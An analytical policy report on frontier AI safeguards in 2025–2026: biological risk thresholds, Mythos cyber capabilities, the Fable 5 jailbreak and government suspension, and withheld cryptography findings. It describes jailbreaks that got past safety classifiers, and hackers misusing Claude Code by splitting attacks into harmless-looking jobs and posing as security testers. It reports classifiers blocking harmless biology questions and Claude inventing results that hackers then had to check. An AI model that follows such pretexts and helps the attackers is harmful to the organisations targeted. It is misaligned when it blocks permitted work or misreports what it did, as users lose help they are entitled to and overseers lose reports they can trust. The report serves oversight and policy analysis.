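On 14 May 2025, Anthropic loosened its promise to protect model weights from theft, just before the promise took effect. Earlier versions had made an exception only for highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. The new version made an exception for all sophisticated insiders and any insider working for a state. Anthropic explained that its main biological concern was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. It added that few employees would be capable of stealing the weights.

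This explanation is reasonable for a thief who keeps the weights, but less so for one who publishes them, since many people would then have a model without safeguards. The timing also weakens the explanation, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether Anthropic had improved its analysis of the threat or had found the original standard too hard to meet in time.

The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy introduced separate thresholds for known weapons (CB-1) and new ones (CB-2). Williams and Freund note that the policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons, and that Anthropic gave no reason for removing them. They also found that Anthropic had kept all its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises about future ones. Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its rivals, but only for models that can automate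 or greatly accelerate the work of large research teams, not for models that only reach a biological threshold.

Anthropic redefined CB-2 three months later. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' terms, describes the earlier wording as focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new wording, a model must be able to replace a scarce specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world, throughout the development and use of a new weapon. The team it helps might have millions of dollars and several recent PhDs, and the weapon could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, a fixed baseline like OpenAI's.

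Anthropic called the change a clarification, according to ConductAtlas, but it probably affected the outcome for Mythos 5. When Anthropic launched that model, it said a version without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That sounds much like the earlier wording but does not meet the new one, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing its most specialised member.

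The practical effect was limited. If a model crosses CB-2, its most serious biological threshold, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of biological work. It did much of this for Mythos 5 anyway, by adding broader biological safeguards to Fable 5, the version of the same model that it offers to the public. Anthropic mainly avoided having to declare that a model had crossed CB-2, which would have put pressure on the company to meet its own recommendation that the whole industry secure such models against much better-resourced attackers.

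OpenAI also left itself room to loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It did this in April 2025, three months before releasing ChatGPT agent, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that contains the High threshold. In its June 2025 post, OpenAI still promised not to release a High capability model until it was confident it had sufficiently reduced the risks.

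### Later models and safeguards that stayed

Anthropic has continued to judge its newest models to be below CB-2, though it held that view of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in this area and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5. Trained scientists matter most at this level, and that month Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked some whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*).

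Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model was below CB-2 but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability. This is a serious problem for an approach that looks for reasons why a model falls short. If a single weakness keeps a model below the threshold, one improvement could remove it, and the company might find out only after training the model.

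Anthropic has kept the ASL-3 protections despite reassuring evidence. When it adopted them for Opus 4, it said it might return to the lighter ones, but its current policy is to maintain or improve them. Its best opportunity to reconsider came with the laboratory trial, in which models of that generation made no significant difference to novices' success. In February 2026, Anthropic described the results of a long laboratory trial it had supported as ambiguous, especially because developers release more powerful models before such a study is finished.

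"Danger could not be ruled out" is a fair description of the evidence, but it makes a provisional safeguard hard to remove. Evidence strong enough to justify lifting the safeguard takes many months to collect, and by then most people have stopped using the model that was tested. Lifting the safeguards on that model alone would help few users. A developer could partly solve this by deciding, before a trial starts, which result would lead it to relax which safeguard on its current models. Otherwise, safeguards are much easier to add than to remove in response to new evidence.

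### The cost to legitimate biologists

Anthropic considered the cost of ASL-3 to the company reasonable, and its early tests suggested that running the classifiers would take only moderately more computing power. But much of the burden falls on users whose harmless questions the classifiers block. Biology is especially difficult to filter because the same work can be beneficial or dangerous. Making a live vaccine involves growing the germ it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxins in snake venom.

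Because attackers are rare, most of the people blocked by even a very accurate filter will be students, patients and researchers. Suppose that 10 in a million conversations about biology come from people planning an attack, and that a filter catches nine of them and blocks only 1 percent of the rest. It will block about 10,000 harmless conversations, more than 1,000 for each dangerous one it catches.

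Fable 5 showed how much such safeguards can disrupt harmless work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said at the June launch that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, but that they took effect in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. That average covered every subject, so it gave little idea of what biologists would experience. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first sent almost all biology questions to an older, less capable model. Users complained that harmless requests set off the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

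In August, after several weeks of rewriting the rules that separate permitted from blocked questions, Anthropic reduced these diversions by about 85 percent. People could more easily ask about symptoms, laboratory results and basic biology, while work in fields such as virology and toxicology remained restricted. The change did not mean that Anthropic had become less worried. Constantin reports Anthropic's finding that Fable 5 could beat experts on some biology tasks and give someone trying to make a weapon significant help that they could not find elsewhere.

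Blocking fewer harmless questions also strengthens the case for using a filter when evidence of danger is uncertain. Suppose that $40 million of the filter's $50 million yearly cost in the earlier example came from blocking harmless questions. Cutting that part by 85 percent would lower the total to $16 million. If the filter still stopped half the attacks, it would be worthwhile once the chance that the model was dangerous exceeded 3.2 percent, instead of 10 percent. Anthropic's 85 percent figure does not show whether the new rules also let more dangerous questions through, and the savings are worth less if they do.

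The new rules are least useful to virologists and toxicologists, whose work may benefit most from a strong model. Anthropic and OpenAI both address this through vetting. From the start of ASL-3, Anthropic offered exemptions from some classifiers to organisations that passed checks on their legitimacy, security and past conduct. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations doing biomedical research can apply for the less restricted Mythos model through a recently expanded programme. OpenAI has also planned access for vetted institutions.

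Exempting some organisations is better than giving everyone the same restrictions, because it lets a developer keep a strict filter for the public without blocking a vaccine laboratory. But it is likely to favour well-known institutions. The original exemptions went to organisations that already had a relationship with Anthropic, and a small laboratory or an independent researcher may find it much harder to qualify.

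### Models without the safeguards

A classifier protects a model only while the developer controls the computers it runs on. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a classifier and train away its refusals. The best open-weight models already score far above experts on written virology questions.

An attacker blocked by Claude or ChatGPT can therefore turn to a downloadable model. The safeguard prevents an attack only if that model isn't good enough or the attacker doesn't think to use it. In the earlier example, the filter cost $50 million and prevented an expected $100 million of damage. If half the attackers it stopped could have succeeded with a downloadable model instead, it would prevent only $50 million and just break even. If nine in ten could have, it would prevent only $10 million.

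In June 2025, OpenAI warned that other organisations might not take the same precautions and that biological capabilities could soon be widely accessible. It suggested measures such as better screening of DNA orders and earlier detection of new diseases, which would work whichever model an attacker used.

Safeguards on the strongest models still have some value, because those models may help with steps that downloadable ones get wrong. But the safeguards delay wide access to that help only until downloadable models catch up. The value of a delay of, say, a year depends largely on whether governments and DNA suppliers use the time to strengthen their own defences.

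## Models withheld and suspended over cyber capability

Withholding a model only gives defenders more time, but in cybersecurity it is fairly clear how they should use it. Once a company fixes a flaw in its software and its customers install the update, attackers can no longer use that flaw, however good their models are. A model that could help attackers find flaws can also help the company find them first. Anthropic relied on this reasoning in April 2026 when it kept a new model off the market. In June, the US government imposed controls that took two later Anthropic models offline for more than two weeks.

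### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outperform all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. In a few weeks it had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. Hackers had already used earlier Claude models in attacks, and Anthropic expected other developers to match Mythos before long.

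Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. It offered the model to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software. It hoped to release models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output.

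Anthropic described three cases involving flaws that developers had already repaired. The first was a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system. The second was in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the third, Mythos combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

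For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the details. The hash does not reveal the details, but once Anthropic publishes them, anyone can recompute it and confirm that Anthropic already had them in April. This handles secrecy better than the private briefing Amodei offered senators in 2023, because the public can eventually check the claim. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic also released a 244-page account of the model's abilities and safety, its first for a model it was not selling.

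### What outside testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model "a step up over previous frontier models", at a time when such models were already improving quickly. Much of the testing used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos solved 73 percent of the expert-level tasks, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. It solved more than 85 percent of easier tasks, which UC Today describes as broadly comparable to rivals such as GPT-5.4.

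Mythos stood out more in long attacks. In AISI's simulation The Last Ones, a model must carry out 32 steps to steal data from a fictional company's network. AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That gap is weak evidence because there were so few attempts. If the two models were equally good, Mythos would still lead by at least that much about 18 percent of the time by chance. But Mythos also completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed that one before.

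Both simulated networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. The results therefore show that Mythos could carry out a long attack on a weak target, but not how it would perform against a company whose security staff were watching.

Sceptics could also point to Mythos's similarity to GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that the two models scored about equally on a range of cyber tests, yet GPT-5.5's launch caused no such alarm. Either Anthropic had been too cautious or OpenAI had not been cautious enough, but the scores don't show which.

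### Cheaper models and the same flaws

The most widely cited challenge came from AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding flaws. It took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the relevant code and gave that code to small, cheap models. Its *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models tested detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. One of them cost 11 cents per million tokens (pieces of text), while Mythos Preview was listed at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

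A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, objects that AISLE had told the models where to look and what kind of flaw to look for. This help matters a lot because most code is sound. Suppose a program has 10,000 sections and one contains a serious flaw. A model that always recognises the flaw but wrongly flags 5 percent of sound sections would produce about 500 false alarms if it searched the whole program, but none if it were given only the flawed section.

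AISLE then built a simple tool that scanned whole programs without being told where to look. AISLE's *System Over Model* says the tool repeatedly found the FreeBSD flaw using similarly small models. The tool also found new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. These are better evidence because AISLE already knew about the original flaw when it built the tool. A second company, Vidoc Security, tried to reproduce Anthropic's findings with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* says the two companies' work undermined the idea that only Mythos could find such flaws, though neither company disputed Mythos's overall performance.

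But finding a flaw is only part of an attack. AISLE's small models did not have to combine several flaws into a working exploit, as Mythos did with Linux, or complete a 32-step intrusion. Anthropic conceded in May that generally available models could already find large numbers of flaws, but said they could not find the most sophisticated ones or exploit flaws as effectively. The sceptics' results therefore weaken the claim that withholding Mythos kept attackers from finding flaws, but leave the concern about exploits mostly intact. They also make it more urgent for defenders to start looking for flaws.

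### How many flaws developers repaired

A head start helps defenders only if they fix the flaws they find. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws rated high or critical in severity, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). While testing Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in Firefox two versions earlier.

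Anthropic separately used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and Mythos rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of these. About 91 percent were real, but only 62 percent were both real and serious. Mythos is therefore good at telling real flaws from false alarms but tends to overstate how serious the flaws are. Anthropic estimated from these checks that its scans had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, which is reasonable if the flaws checked first were typical of the rest.

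Repairs came much more slowly:

| Serious flaws in open-source software, as of 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by Mythos | 6,202 |
| Confirmed as real and serious by people | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

Only 14 percent of the reported flaws had been patched, partly because maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and much of that time remained. Anthropic also thought it was missing some patches that maintainers had made without announcing them. But many maintainers are overworked volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Businesses fixing their own code were much faster, using another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

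The time defenders have depends on when attackers can get a similar model. AISI found that DeepSeek's downloadable V4-Pro matched the cyber ability of a leading model released five months earlier, whereas in 2025 downloadable models had been 6 to 10 months behind. AISI cautioned that this result did not show how soon such models would match Mythos. Still, five months is less than twice the 90 days that maintainers normally get to fix a single flaw, and users also need time to install each update.

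Restricting access reliably is also hard. In April, outsiders reached Mythos using information from a data breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the government approved a list of 111 organisations and later learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, but the episode damaged trust just before Anthropic's next release.

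### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directed agencies to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model would be a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects secret government networks, would decide which models passed the threshold.

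Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement with developers. A developer could ask whether a model under development was covered and, if it was, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government would help choose those partners. The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, which addressed the bottleneck Glasswing had run into.

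The new threshold depends on a direct measure of what a model can do, which should be a better guide than the computing thresholds in Biden's 2023 order. But because the new threshold is secret, the public cannot judge whether it is sensible, and developers cannot work out for themselves whether they have crossed it, as they could with Biden's. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may have to ask whether its model is covered.

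The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary arrangement leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. Mandatory rules were the obvious remedy, but nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause did not stop agencies from using powers they already had under other laws, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

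### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of its new Mythos 5 model, with safeguards to block dangerous cyber requests as well as biological ones. Eighteen days earlier, Anthropic had said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release models as capable as Mythos. It had since doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem, and outside groups, including the US and British governments, had helped test the safeguards.

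Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, and the company told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. According to Herrera and Nolan, the officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who was leading the government's response to Mythos.

At about 1 p.m. on 12 June, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, an Anthropic source told Axios. Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

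### The officials' case

Officials started from Anthropic's own warnings. In April the company had said that Mythos was too dangerous to release, and Fable 5 was a later model of the same class behind filters. If the filters failed, anyone could have the abilities that Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders. On this view, the model's danger was already established, and the only question was whether its safeguards worked. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, who made a similar point more harshly. He said that people will eventually believe a company that keeps describing its product as a munition.

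Several sources told the government that the safeguards did not work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials. Wired's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that the White House asked the NSA to help review the problem, and that the agency concluded Fable 5's safeguards could be stripped away. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials said the jailbreak gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos.

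Officials also blamed Anthropic's response. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the government had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks said the administration then imposed the controls reluctantly and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Multiple sources told Fox Business the government had made clear beforehand that Fable 5 would be the first test of the new executive order.

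When critics asked why the government had singled out Anthropic, an official told Axios that other models did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. The government may have had another motive. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised this when discussing the jailbreak.

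Amazon's warning deserves some weight because the company had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from the outcome. The NSA is also well qualified to judge a cyber threat. But the government published neither the NSA's review nor any example of what the jailbreak had produced, so "strip away" could mean anything from one unblocked answer to complete failure.

### Anthropic's case

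Anthropic argued that officials had mistaken a gap in the safeguards for access to the capabilities behind them. Its classifiers deliberately block any request that doesn't look clearly safe, including many that are probably harmless. A narrow jailbreak may get only those harmless requests through. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

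Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's fullest account of the evidence. In Amazon's tests, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak gave access to routine defensive work and to none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

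The company also disputed the officials' account of its behaviour. Sources close to Anthropic said that it never refused to fix a problem, that the first call contained no details, and that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The company had told the government several times about the planned release, and the government had not objected. Anthropic said that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, developers would have to stop releasing new models, because every safeguard in the industry has similar weaknesses.

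Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's reaction "seems way out of line" with it. She thought the model had done what it was meant to do for people defending their systems. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that a less powerful Claude model had helped him produce working ransomware in a demonstration.

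This evidence also has weaknesses. Anthropic itself ran the comparison with other models and gave Moussouris the report. Its statement of 12 June mentioned only minor, previously known flaws, and it first mentioned the exploit code 18 days later. Even so, the public evidence favours Anthropic on what the jailbreak unlocked. Anthropic named the models it had tested and said what each could do, while officials made a larger claim and published nothing to support it. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

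That does not fully answer the officials' concern. Outsiders found a gap within days of the launch, even though thousands of hours of testing had produced reassuring results, so someone might soon have found a more serious one. But that risk would have been a reason to test Fable 5 further, or to block more cyber requests for a while, before cutting off people who used it for unrelated tasks such as writing essays.

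### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it. These allow the Commerce Department to send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department had used such letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

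The law also covers "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. This rule is hard to apply to Fable 5 because its users never receive the model. They send requests to Anthropic's computers and get answers back.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the legal framework at least "facially plausible". A model's weights fit the definition of technology well, but controlling them would affect Anthropic's foreign employees and hardly any customers. Rozenshtein suggests that some of the model's answers might also count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. This could justify blocking them, but a ban on all foreign use would also require showing that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was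 the fact in dispute.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it said that potential access to a technology did not count as receiving it. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members did not think existing law covered it. The regulation cited in the letter concerns military intelligence in particular countries, but the order applied to every foreign national. The letter also did not specify the military use at issue.

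The export rules were poorly suited to the threat, because a jailbreak works equally well for American and foreign criminals. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the order would still have let American hackers use Fable 5 while barring British hospitals from it.

On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the facts behind the decision. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026) asks which tests the department relied on, whether other available models had the same capability, whether it judged them by the same standard, and what would lead it to lift the restriction. An analyst of marginal risk would ask much the same questions. Five days later, the company Legion Legaltech sued the government, arguing among other things that the law did not treat the use of a model as an export.

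### How access returned

Talks in Washington were deadlocked by 16 June, but on 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce.

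Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time and sent the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also interrupted harmless programming work more often. If Anthropic's tests were right, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws, so sending the requests there was an odd remedy.

The company also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to supply staff and computing power for joint research. These promises may matter more than the classifier. Officials at first reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible, but the government lifted the controls without getting them. Its decision therefore does not show which kinds of jailbreak it will tolerate in future. The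 law firm Spencer Fane titled its analysis of the withdrawal of the controls *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

By October, Anthropic had turned the exceptional access it gave through Project Glasswing into a regular programme. Security professionals can now apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, with fewer restrictions than usual.

### What evidence should justify a recall

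Anthropic and its critics in government agreed that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but disagreed about how much evidence it needs to do so. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had written that the government should have this power over models that outside assessment showed to be unacceptably risky. Anthropic repeated on 12 June that the power should exist, under a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

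There are at least four possible standards:

| Evidence required for a recall | Did the public evidence on Fable 5 meet it? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Any jailbreak | Yes | Probably every model would fail |
| A jailbreak that gives help unavailable from other models | No, according to Anthropic's tests | The answer depends on which other models count |
| A universal jailbreak | No | A narrow jailbreak could still do serious harm |
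| Attackers using the jailbreak | No | Some of the damage has already happened |

The best starting point seems to be restricting a model only if it gives attackers help that other models can't, because withdrawing it prevents little if they can switch to an equally good one. But the baseline for that comparison has to be chosen carefully, as it does in biology. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available before Mythos, would prevent one careless release from lowering the standard for everyone, but it could also keep one company restricted long after the same help was available everywhere.

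Anthropic has proposed a more detailed scale and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily other people could obtain the technique. The Amazon finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. With a shared scale, each side in June would at least have had to say what it was claiming. But companies should not design the scale alone, because they avoid a recall when a jailbreak scores low.

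The standard should also depend on how long the restriction lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that suspending a model costs $30 million a day, and that a jailbreak that truly unlocked its abilities would cause an expected $600 million of damage a day. Suspension is then worthwhile if the chance that the jailbreak truly unlocks those abilities exceeds 5 percent. Officials who have just heard an alarming report might reasonably put the chance at 10 percent. If tests over the weekend show that much weaker models can do the same things, the chance might drop to 1 percent, and each further day of suspension would cost $30 million to prevent an expected $6 million of damage.

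Thin evidence can therefore justify an emergency suspension for a few days, provided that someone independent tests the claim at once and the suspension ends unless the tests support it. The order of 12 June had no such limit. Anthropic said on the first evening that GPT-5.5 could match what the jailbreak had produced. Government testers could probably have checked this within days, but the controls lasted 18 days.

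### How a voluntary review came to be called licensing

The effects soon reached other companies. On 26 June, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned to make the model available to everyone. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. All this happened before the voluntary arrangement in the executive order existed.

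Officials finished the arrangement in early August but did not publish it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (3 August) reports that a White House official confirmed its completion but gave no details. Later that month, Adam Conner argued against it in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. The centre is a liberal think tank, but people close to the events had already used the same description. One told Axios in June that the Fable 5 order amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime" because no company would now defy the White House.

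Conner argues that several steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. The government sets a standard for powerful models, helps decide who gets them early, and has approved the date of a public launch. The executive order says that none of this is compulsory. But Conner doubts that a company would feel free to refuse a request after the government forced another company's best models off the market. An administration official had also told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration.

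The administration's defenders could reply that OpenAI chose to cooperate, that the delay lasted only 12 days, and that a government needs some warning before the public gets a powerful tool for hacking. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that Congress may need to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models. Conner's main objection is that, without published rules, a president could favour one company over another or delay a critic's model, and nobody outside would know.

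"De facto licensing" fairly describes the pressure on companies, but the arrangement lacks the protections of an ordinary licence, whose applicants can usually read the criteria, expect an answer by a certain date and appeal against a refusal. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the public still did not know which models the arrangement covered, who had seen it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. By then, members of Congress had introduced bills that would give such decisions a legal basis.

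### The withheld findings in cryptography

Anthropic and OpenAI withheld knowledge their models had helped uncover. On 5 December, they announced that their researchers, working separately with unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), says that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

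The companies withheld their methods, the names of the affected systems, and the exact dates of the discoveries. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models, and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They had reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose.

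Such secrecy is easier to justify here than it was for GPT-2. Developers can often fix an ordinary software flaw in weeks, but a weakness in the mathematics of a cryptographic scheme affects every system that uses it, and replacing the scheme in all of them takes years. Publishing the method early would help attackers much more than defenders, who need to move to the post-quantum standards and can do so without knowing how the attack works.

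That same week, Anthropic published papers that included a theoretical attack on encryption designed for the quantum era. Because the attack was published, independent cryptographers could examine it and reassure the public that it was impractical. For the withheld weaknesses, the public has to rely on the word of two companies and a government, although separate discoveries by two competitors are more convincing than a claim by one.

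Partial disclosure also caused problems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of confusing messages before the joint statement. On 2 December, the NSA called for the move to new encryption to speed up immediately, while a separate official statement that day said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, and the price of Bitcoin plunged. A fuller account might have calmed people, but it might also have shown attackers where to look.

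The secrecy will not last forever. Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, so a third developer or a hostile government could do the same. The joint statement acknowledges that American laboratories are not alone in doing this research, and it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish replacing their own cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned, and to finish their most critical systems before then.

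## Misuse found in deployed systems and harm to victims

A company that runs a model on its own computers can see what people ask it to do, including people who mean harm. No test or trial provides this kind of evidence. But the company decides which cases to investigate and publish, and outsiders can rarely check its account.

### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' computers. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that they got into a handful.

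The hackers built a framework that split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

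Anthropic estimated that people contributed 10 to 20 percent of the effort. If so, the same staff could run five to ten times as many attacks as they could by hand. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, similarly said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

Neither figure measures uplift. Both seem to leave out the work of building the framework, which Klein called the hardest part. Hackers already automate much of their work with ordinary tools. Claude also invented some of its results, including passwords that did not work, so people had to check what it reported.

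Anthropic kept Claude Code on the market but banned the accounts it found over ten days, notified affected organisations and the authorities, and improved the classifiers that detect cyber misuse.

Critics mostly objected to what Anthropic had left out. Anthropic published no "indicators of compromise", such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, which investigators of a break-in usually publish so that other organisations can check whether the same group attacked them. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, pointed out that defenders therefore could not tell whether they had been victims too. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing tools could detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research laboratories.

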